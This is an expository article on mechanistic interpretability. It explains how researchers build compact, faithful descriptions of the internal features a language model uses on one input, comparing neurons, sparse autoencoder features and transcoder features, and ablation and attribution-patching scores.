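# Compact descriptions of which internal features a model uses on a given input

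## What it means to describe a model's work on one input

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. The network produces a very large number of intermediate values before it reaches this prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the prediction from those values and the weights that generate them. Researchers in this field can compactly describe a model's work on one input with a short list or small graph of the internal features that account for what the model did.

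After the words "The athlete that the managers like", an English speaker continues with "does" rather than "do", because the subject is "the athlete". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traces how Pythia-70M, a small open language model, handles sentences of this type. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others mark the boundary of the clause between the subject and its verb and help carry the subject's number past it, and a last group makes the matching verb forms more likely. Researchers want descriptions of this kind, and most of the difficulty is in knowing whether they are true of the network or only pleasant to read.

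### Activations, neurons and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector of numbers for each token of the input and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received:

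stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, as are the outputs and inner values of the blocks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that unrolling the equation gives the stream at any depth as the original input vector plus everything the earlier blocks added. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much each part contributed.

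Inside the MLP, a first matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of the longer vector separately, and a second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. Neurons are convenient units for a description because the network already computes them, so a researcher can read them off without training anything extra. However, many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that stands for a single concept is called monosemantic. If a list contains a polysemantic neuron, the reader cannot tell which of its concepts activated it.

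The coordinates of the residual stream are even worse units of description than MLP neurons, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would give an equivalent model with entirely different coordinates. The MLP's nonlinear function acts along the neuron axes, which gives them a special status but does not guarantee that concepts line up with them.

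In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an influential explanation of why a network would mix concepts in this way. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition. Four features shared the plane as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, all five fitted, arranged as a pentagon.

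The pentagon shows how features interfere with each other and why a network can tolerate it. If the five directions have length one and a single feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction, 72 degrees away, gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, although the neighbouring feature is absent. Readings along the two far directions give about −0.81. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero removes the far readings, and subtracting 0.31 first removes the near ones as well. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, their interference adds up to 0.62, and subtracting 0.31 no longer removes it. The scheme therefore works only when features are rare enough that this seldom happens. Spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

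Under superposition, each neuron's axis cuts across many feature directions, so polysemantic neurons are to be expected. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in toy networks but said it was very unclear how much carries over to real ones. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also dispute the practical conclusion that neurons are poor units for describing a model's work, with results in which MLP neurons serve about as well as learned features. The case against neurons is weaker than it was in 2023, but it is why most compact descriptions today use other units.

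### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, then perhaps one can learn the stock. That is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network which researchers train on a model's activations after the model itself is finished. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) set out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, two equations do the work. For an activation x,

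encode: c = ReLU(Mx + b)

decode: x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The rows of the matrix M are the features f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each a direction of length one, and together they form the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector c holds the coefficients, and a feature is active when its coefficient is not zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and the rebuilt x̂, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. (One would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but that count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow.)

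In a toy example, the activation is x = (2, 1) and the dictionary has three features: f₁ = (1, 0) for French text, f₂ = (0, 1) for a plural subject, and f₃ = (0.6, −0.8) for legal terms. The encoder first takes the dot product of x with each feature, which gives 2, 1 and 0.4. The input contains no legal terms; the 0.4 is interference, which arises because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Adding the bias b = −0.5 to each value gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.1, and ReLU turns the −0.1 into zero. The decoder then returns x̂ = 1.5 f₁ + 0.5 f₂ = (1.5, 0.5).

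Two features are active, so the L0 of this activation is 2. L0 is the number of active features, and in practice it is much larger. In one common design, the researcher sets a maximum L0 in advance, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range. The dictionaries that contain these features are large. Marks and colleagues used 64 features for every dimension of the activation, which comes to 32,768 for the 512-dimensional stream of Pythia-70M.

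The rebuilt activation in the toy case is also wrong. The subtraction that removed the false reading also took 0.5 from each true one, leaving a remainder of (0.5, 0.5), called the error term. Marks and colleagues write every activation exactly as the sum of its active features, a constant, and the error term. In their autoencoders, the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the activation's variance. The error term is an unlabeled vector, and a description that omits it describes a slightly different model from the one that gave the answer.

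### Active features and influential features

For any input, the encoder lists the features present in the activation, but later layers may leave many of them unused.

Suppose the rest of the toy network computes a preference for plural over singular verbs as 0.1 times the activation's first number plus the second. The full activation (2, 1) gives 1.2. The French feature contributes 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 of this, and the plural feature contributes 0.5, although its coefficient is only a third as large. Ranking the features by coefficient would therefore put the one with less effect first. The error term contributes the remaining 0.55, nearly half of the total, although it has only a tenth of the activation's squared length. Real networks are not linear in this way, but in them too a feature with a smaller coefficient can have a larger effect, and a small error term can account for much of the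 output.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared how active features are with how much they influence the output of Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They inserted an SAE at the ninth layer and used reading-comprehension questions that the model already answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they deleted features and counted exact matches with the right answer. Deleting the ten features with the largest average coefficients left 91.81% of the answers intact, while deleting the ten with the largest estimated influence left 51.21%. Deleting only the top feature in each ranking left 94.79% and 80.45%, respectively. Deleting the ten least influential features left 98.14%, and deleting more of the lowest-ranked features, up to half the number active on a typical token, changed almost nothing further.

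These figures come mainly from one layer and one kind of question. Coefficients are still some guide to which features matter, since features with very small coefficients were also safe to delete. But the figures show that a strongly active feature may contribute little to the answer, and that many of the active features aren't needed to explain it. A compact description should therefore name the features that influence this output on this input.

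The features a model uses on one input can also be confused with the features that matter across a dataset. Much of the literature studies a task rather than a single input. The researcher collects several hundred examples of, say, addition, scores every component on each example, averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring components. Barez and colleagues distinguish this task-level search from the query-level search, which looks at a single prompt. Averaging removes the quirks of individual examples, as intended, but it can also merge separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter while keeping the task the same. They then tested whether the components found on one variant also explained the model's behaviour on another.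 This held in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. A list of the components that matter for a task may therefore include some that play no role in a given example and omit some that do.

### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Influence is causal, so the basic way to measure it is to intervene in the computation. In ablation, researchers replace a unit's value and observe how the output changes. For example, Cunningham and colleagues studied a feature that is active on certain apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the score of the token "s" fell the most, as expected for a feature that helps to complete words like "let's".

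The simplest way to replace a unit's original value is to set it to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, objected that zero is arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on the unit's usual level, and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used the unit's average value over similar sentences, which removes what varies between those sentences and keeps what is constant. A third option is to insert the unit's value from a different, chosen input, such as the same sentence with a plural subject. Each replacement removes different information, so a score means little unless the reader knows which one the researcher used.

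One also needs a number to measure the model's output, usually the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John on a trip to a shop, and stop just as John hands a drink to somebody. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, should then prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences.

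Now let C be a circuit, meaning the set of units that someone offers as the explanation. Write m(M) for the logit difference of the whole model, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, m(M∖C) for its value when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) for its value when everything is ablated. Marks and colleagues, and after them Arora and colleagues, use two ratios:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

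completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. A low completeness score is good, despite the name, because it means that little of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, which makes the right answer about 55 times as probable as the wrong one. The difference is 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.65 with the circuit alone, and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. The behaviour to explain is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. Faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.90, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.20. The circuit can therefore produce nine tenths of the preference by itself, and the rest of the network can still produce a fifth of it. These shares add up to more than one, so either the circuit and the rest of the network can each produce some of the same preference, or they interact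 and their effects do not simply add.

This kind of redundancy is common enough that faithfulness alone is not a sufficient test. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that normally do not do this but start to when the regular ones are ablated. A circuit that listed only the regular heads could appear faithful, but ablating it would activate the backups, and the completeness score would show that the circuit was missing heads.

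Both ratios can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit can beat the full model if it leaves out parts that push against the right answer. It can also fall below the baseline. Rai and colleagues tested a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about which object is in which box, and its faithfulness was −0.17. On a single input, m(M) and m(∅) may also be close together, and dividing by their tiny difference can give almost any value.

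The vocabulary also varies. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of the behaviour the named parts explain, so higher is better. They also define sufficiency and necessity scores that do not subtract the fully ablated baseline from both terms. With the numbers above, sufficiency is 3.65 / 4.0 ≈ 0.91 and necessity is 1 − 1.2 / 4.0 = 0.70. Because different formulas give different scores for the same measurements, a reader comparing a 0.70 from one paper with a 0.20 from another has to know both formulas.

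### Short, faithful and readable

A description of a model's work on one input has to be short, faithful to what the model computed, and readable by a person. Each is easy to achieve without the others. A complete record of the computation is faithful but too long to be useful to a reader. A plausible sentence is short and readable but may have nothing to do with what the model computed. A list of twenty unlabelled vectors could be short and faithful, but a reader wouldn't know what the vectors represent.

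These demands can conflict in practice. Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 nodes, on average over four types of sentence, to recover most of Pythia-70M's performance on verb agreement. But for the sentences about athletes and managers, they wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand, so they raised the threshold for inclusion. The resulting 86 nodes give a clear explanation in terms of subject detectors and clause boundaries, but their faithfulness is 0.21, which means they recover about a fifth of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues remark that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

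Someone checking a model's reasoning needs a description that is short, faithful, and built from meaningful features. Arora and colleagues' motive is that a faithful circuit may reveal intermediate steps that the model doesn't state, which an overseer would want to know about before relying on the answer. The description must be short because the overseer's time is limited. The features need meanings so that the overseer can compare them with the reasons that should have decided the case. If the description is unfaithful, the overseer will approve or reject a computation that never took place. This failure is the hardest to notice from the outside, because an unfaithful description can be just as persuasive as a faithful one.

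To describe a model's work on one input, researchers first choose the units: neurons, SAE features, or the features of a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what an MLP layer computes. They then score the units on that input. Ablating thousands of units one by one is slow, so researchers mostly use attribution methods, which estimate the effects of many units at once. Linking the high-scoring units gives a graph of which features influence which others. Researchers can then measure the description's length in features or, more strictly, in bits, and test by ablation whether it holds. A separate line of work decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations to try to get a short description. Researchers also have to judge how short a description can be before it misleads, and what a reader can conclude from it.

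## Choosing the units: neurons, autoencoder features or transcoder features

A description can only include the units its author chose beforehand. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training. SAE features and transcoder features come from a dictionary that someone has to train. The dictionary only approximates the model, so any description built on it also has an error term.

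### What each unit rebuilds

In the Llama and Gemma models that much of this work uses, the MLP is gated. Two matrices, W_gate and W_up, each expand the input x, and the neuron values are

h = σ(W_gate x) × (W_up x), multiplied entry by entry

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU (a function called SiLU in Llama and GELU in Gemma). A third matrix, the down-projection W_down, then turns h into the output W_down h. Researchers call h the MLP activations and W_down h the MLP outputs. The output is exactly the sum of each neuron's value times that neuron's column in W_down, so a list of all the neurons leaves no error. The list is very long, though. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or about 348,000 values per token, and almost none of them are exactly zero. Neurons also describe only the MLPs, because attention blocks do not have any.

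An SAE reconstructs the activation at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, as a sum of features, and its error term is the part of the activation missing from that sum. It can therefore describe what is present at that place regardless of which blocks wrote it there, but it is less useful for explaining how an MLP computed something. Suppose an MLP writes "Paris" into the stream only when its input contains both "France" and "capital". One SAE may have features for the two conditions and another may have a feature for the result, but the MLP connects them through thousands of neurons and a nonlinear function.

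A transcoder covers that step with a single sparse network. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one for each MLP in Gemma 3 4B:

coefficients: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), keeping only the 48 largest

output: TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, and the transcoder is trained to make TC(x) as close as possible to the MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder vector for what it reads and a decoder vector for what it writes, so one feature could read "France" and "capital" and write "Paris". Yang and colleagues keep the error term, MLP(x) − TC(x), as a separate node in their graphs.

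Features in a cross-layer transcoder read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, whereas per-layer transcoder features write only to their own layer's MLP output. A concept that persists through ten layers can therefore be one unit instead of the ten that per-layer transcoders might need. However, each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, an average of 17.5 per feature in a 34-layer model. Each layer also still has its own error term, which is the part of its MLP output that features from that layer and earlier ones don't reconstruct. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them.

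The computing power needed to train feature dictionaries varies widely. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), training an SAE on a small model takes hours, while Gemma Scope, a full open suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. Yang and colleagues used dictionaries of 163,840 features per layer, 16 for every neuron, and trained them on 144,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each plus 216,000 examples with images. A researcher whose model already has a public suite can skip this training.

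### How many features are active

The encoder gives every feature a raw score, and a selection rule decides which scores become coefficients. There are three common rules.

ReLU keeps every positive score, so the number of active features varies from token to token. The researcher controls this number only indirectly, by setting the strength of the penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k on every token and training needs no sparsity penalty. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so k is only the average L0 per token.

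JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. The training penalty is proportional to the number of active features. Because that number changes in jumps, training uses an approximate gradient. The strength of the penalty sets the average number of active features per token (L0), but individual tokens can have more or fewer.

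In the following example, a dictionary has five features and the JumpReLU thresholds are all 0.5.

| Raw scores on one token | Active under ReLU | Active under TopK, k = 2 | Active under JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3, −0.8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0.9, −0.2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

On the second token, TopK drops two features with substantial scores, and their contributions go into the error term. On the third token, it keeps two features with weak scores that may be interference. The length of a TopK list therefore doesn't indicate how many features had substantial scores at that token.

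The rules also affect the size of the coefficients. In the earlier toy example, removing the false reading of 0.4 also reduced each true reading by 0.5. TopK with k = 2, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, would keep the true readings in full and rebuild (2, 1) exactly. Real dictionaries do less well. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that Gemma Scope's JumpReLU reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the original activations.

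Changing L0 changes what the features represent as well as how many are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which too few active features made the dictionary more likely to merge correlated concepts into one feature, while too many allowed other meaningless mixtures.

### Neurons against autoencoder features

Most researchers turned to learned dictionaries because they believed that neurons were too polysemantic to give short circuits. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement sentences, which follow four patterns. The simplest has only a subject, such as "The parents", and the model should predict "are". Another puts a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The last two use a relative clause, with the verb to be predicted inside the clause in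 one and after it in the other. Each sentence is paired with a version in which the subject is switched between singular and plural.

For each pattern, the researchers scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set all the other units to their average values and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. The candidate units were MLP activations; the raw coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream; and SAE features for those same three vectors. The SAEs came from the public Llama Scope suite and had eight features per dimension. An SAE's error term could be included as a node if it scored high enough, which favours the SAEs because an unlabelled vector then counts as one unit.

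The researchers first scored the units with integrated gradients, a method that averages a unit's estimated effect over several steps between the twin sentence and the original. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar performance. SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but the gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, an attribution rule that needs only one backward pass. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. MLP activations also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers scored units without the twin sentences, and when they set ablated units to zero instead of the average.

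The 100-fold difference matters because earlier comparisons had mostly used MLP outputs to represent "neurons". Arora and colleagues suggest that it arises because the activations have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with individual axes. For example, with two neurons, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes along which ReLU acts, so replacing the neurons with rotated versions would change what the network computes.

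No such function acts on the individual coordinates of the MLP outputs, which are the same as the residual stream's coordinates. The down-projection mixes all the neurons, so a single active neuron affects nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 output coordinates. If a neuron for plural subjects writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into a four-dimensional output, a circuit can include that event with one MLP activation but would need four output coordinates. The scores fit this explanation but do not prove it. MLP activations had more extreme scores than the other raw coordinates, so a few of them covered more of the total effect. The top-scoring MLP activations were also spread across the layers, whereas the top-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

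In an appendix, Arora and colleagues repeat the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. Circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs in the 2B model, and substantially smaller in the 9B model. They describe the neurons as competitive with the SAEs, a weaker claim than the parity they report for Llama. In the 2B model, increasing the SAE dictionary from about 16,000 to about 65,000 features did not make the SAE circuits noticeably smaller.

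These results show that neuron circuits can be small, at least for verb agreement. The 200 neurons are a circuit for a sentence pattern, with scores averaged over 300 pairs, so some may play no part in a particular sentence. Only MLP neurons were candidates for ablation, so the attention blocks kept running normally. The comparison also counts units but does not measure whether a person can interpret them.

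The evidence on readability is mixed. Some neurons in the agreement circuit have clear meanings, such as one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. But a neuron in layer 19 takes negative values on plural English subjects and positive values on what seem to be forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. An automatic labelling system described its negative side as "direct references to objects or concepts", which is too general to suggest that the neuron tracks plural subjects.

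Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a single question, about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every input. From the 257 high-scoring neurons that remained, they chose 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups match those that other researchers found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model. Amplifying or suppressing the neurons changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, which is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. However, they make up only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

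### What learned features add

The main argument for learned features is superposition, which would spread concepts over many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) compared neurons with transcoder features to see how much this matters in practice. They treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units and kept roughly the 50 strongest per token, which makes the MLP resemble a TopK transcoder.

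They then tested how easily one could distinguish a unit's activating examples from those of other units. For the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the examples came from the whole range of activation, neurons did noticeably worse, because a neuron's weaker activations fall into several clusters with different meanings. Researchers usually label a neuron from its strongest examples, so the label is reasonable if the neuron is strongly active on the input but much less reliable if it is only moderately active.

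Learned features have a clear advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases, found the unit that best detected each one, and looked at the text that activated this unit most. That text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons. Yet the best neurons scored an average of 0.988, where 1 is perfect, at separating texts with and without the phrase. A unit can therefore be an excellent detector on a test set without representing the concept. The gap may be smaller in models with more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which divides its MLPs into many specialised parts, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

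For other concepts the advantage is less clear. Neurons detected concepts as well as or better than transcoders in all eight of Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparisons on standard classification tasks. An earlier benchmark cited in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* had found SAE features better than neurons, both at detecting concepts and on automatic interpretability scores. But the survey also reports a control experiment that makes such scores less impressive. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an SAE at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained only the rest. This SAE scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability and 0.69 for detecting a concept with a single feature, against 0.90 and 0.72 for a fully trained one. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that training the feature directions has helped. Training them does clearly help with some uses.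 An SAE with a random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones on a test that involved controlling GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John.

Some of the features a transcoder learns closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its encoder and its decoder point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, such features were rare in early layers but made up around half of all active features in late ones. In late layers of the Gemma 3 family, they accounted for 57.9% of activations in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model. Neuron features are active only about a third as often as the neurons they match, so the transcoder may keep only a neuron's clearest uses.

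The remaining features depend more on the random seed. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other dictionary, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and about half of those were neuron features. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in SAEs. Two SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared a little over half their features, and two trained on Llama 3.1 8B shared about a tenth. These SAEs were trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens, and longer training might increase the overlap. Still, if a description depends on a feature that disappears when someone retrains the dictionary, that feature may be only one of many possible ways to divide up the activation.

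Neurons are not more accurate on every measure either. In Gemma 3 4B, the 50 or so strongest neurons gave a worse estimate of the MLP output than its average would have. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map to correct the output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders still rebuilt the output vector much more accurately. Some of what a transcoder rebuilds therefore makes little difference to the model's predictions. In attribution graphs built without the correction, error terms accounted for less of the influence with Gemma Scope transcoders than with neurons, when both used the same number of units per token, from 10 to 100. TopK transcoders had no such advantage over neurons.

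### What the error term contains

A description could safely leave out the error term if it were random noise. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations and fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. The map explained between 15 and 72% of the error's variance on held-out activations, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained.

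The part of the error that a linear map can predict consists of directions that the SAE systematically misses, which may include features that a larger dictionary would learn. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error and argue that it probably isn't a sum of undiscovered features. They trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the argument rests more on how the errors change with dictionary size. In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Allowing more active features did reduce the nonlinear error, but it also made the list of features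 longer.

When Engels and colleagues added each part of the SAE error back into the reconstruction separately, each restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. They also describe an earlier finding that SAE errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same length. In later tests, the errors did no more harm than changes in the direction from one real activation to another. This suggests that the errors lie along directions the model uses, which would explain why random noise is a poor comparison.

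Later work has supported parts of this picture. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error on that text, and less of that error was linearly predictable, as one would expect if they had learned features that the general SAEs missed. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared SAEs on attention layers with a method that imitates the attention heads. The two methods had larger errors on many of the same tokens, although their training goals differ. The paper tentatively attributes this to a mismatch between sparse dictionaries in general and the way models represent information.

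The error term also changes when the features change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that adding the error terms to a set of transcoders reproduces the original model exactly, but only on the input that supplied those errors. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows the problem more directly by intervening on a model and then trying to reproduce the effect by inserting the correct new coefficients at a later SAE. The prediction was still off when it used the error term from before the intervention, but was exact up to rounding with the updated error term. So some of the intervention's effect passed through the error term, and a list of features would not show that part.

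A transcoder can also be wrong in a way that its error term does not show, because the term corrects the output on one input regardless of how the features produced it. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the MLP's and the transcoder's outputs respond to small changes in the input. The neuron features responded much like the MLP, but most of the other features did not. In late layers, the strongest neurons alone matched the MLP's responses at least as well as the full transcoder did. These results are a reason for caution about the claim in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) that a transcoder is a true "functional substitute" for the MLP.

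### A rule for choosing

The choice of unit depends first on the question. For questions about what the MLPs contributed to an answer, neurons are the best starting point because they need no extra training and introduce no approximation error. Arora and colleagues recommend trying them thoroughly before turning to learned features. Neurons work best in late layers and when the important ones are strongly active. For questions about what information is present at a token, including information that attention brought there, the right choice is an SAE on the residual stream. Transcoder features are better for a specific phrase or a computation in the early layers, because neurons rarely isolate such narrow concepts. Transcoders also suit questions about how one concept leads to another through an MLP, and cross-layer transcoders are worth the extra compute when the same concept would otherwise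 reappear in layer after layer.

The choice also depends on which dictionaries exist. Without a public dictionary for the exact model, neurons are usually the only option that takes little compute. Papers that instead split the weights into parameter components have so far reported compute requirements only for small models. If the inputs come from a specialised field, a dictionary trained on data from that field should leave less unexplained than a general one. With any dictionary, it is worth checking whether the features the explanation relies on reappear in one trained with another seed.

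Finally, the choice of units depends on how much error the description can tolerate. Scoring the error term on the input in question, just as one scores the features, is a better guide than the variance that a dictionary explains, because a small error can have a large effect on the output. If the error term has less influence than the weakest feature on the list, it is enough to report it. If it has more influence than features that the reader is supposed to rely on, the first thing to try is a dictionary with a higher L0, since a wider one with the same L0 may not reduce the nonlinear part of the error. If the error is still too large, the researcher can go back to neurons and accept a longer list with less readable labels.

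## Scoring each feature's contribution on one input

If 100 features are active at every token and layer, a 20-token prompt in a 26-layer model has 52,000 active features. To decide which belong in a short description, researchers score each feature by its contribution to a chosen output m, usually a logit difference. Ablation gives the most direct score, and most other methods estimate its result in less time.

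### Ablating one feature at a time

The effect of feature i is

effect = m(original run) − m(run with cᵢ replaced by cᵢ′)

Here cᵢ is the feature's coefficient on this input and cᵢ′ is its replacement: zero, an average, or the value on a twin input. Everything after the feature then runs as usual. A positive effect means that the feature supported the output. (Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.)

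The method needs one forward pass for the original run and one for each feature, or 52,001 in the example above. Using a twin input adds a pass to supply the replacement values. The method doesn't need a backward pass, the step that computes gradients by working back from the output through the network.

With SAE features, it is best to subtract only (cᵢ − cᵢ′)fᵢ from the activation and leave the error term in place. Rebuilding the activation from its features alone removes the error term, which also changes the output, so the score mixes that effect with the feature's own.

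### Gradient times change

Attribution patching replaces the many ablations with a linear estimate:

score = (cᵢ − cᵢ′) × ∂m/∂cᵢ

The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to the coefficient, measured on the original input. One backward pass gives g, the gradient of m with respect to a whole activation, and the scores of everything in that activation follow from dot products:

feature: (cᵢ − cᵢ′)(fᵢ · g)

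error term: (ε − ε′) · g

In the toy network with the French and plural features, g was (0.1, 1) and the replacements were zero. The contributions of the two features and the error term (0.15, 0.5 and 0.55) were exactly these scores.

With a twin input, attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. If the replacement is zero, it takes only one forward pass and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) used the same estimate to score the connections between a model's components, and reported better circuits than those from the slower search methods of the time.

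The estimate is wrong when the slope changes between the original value and the replacement. If m = c² and c = 1, the slope is 2, so the score is 2, but setting c to zero lowers m by only 1. Including the next term of the Taylor series, which uses the second derivative, reduces the score to the correct value of 1.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) apply this correction to language models and define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the first estimate. The score is 0.5 in the example, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing the correction for one component takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

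Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature comes mostly from the network downstream of the component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They recommend screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a poor reliability score. However, that score already contains the correction, so screening saves work only when the correction applied is the multi-step version, which takes more compute. They leave SAE features to future work.

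### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with a changing slope by averaging it over N points between the replacement and the original value:

score = (cᵢ − cᵢ′) × average of ∂m/∂cᵢ over the N points

Marks and colleagues used ten points. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, and features in different layers need separate passes because changing an early feature also changes the later ones. The amount of computation therefore grows with both the number of points, N, and the number of layers.

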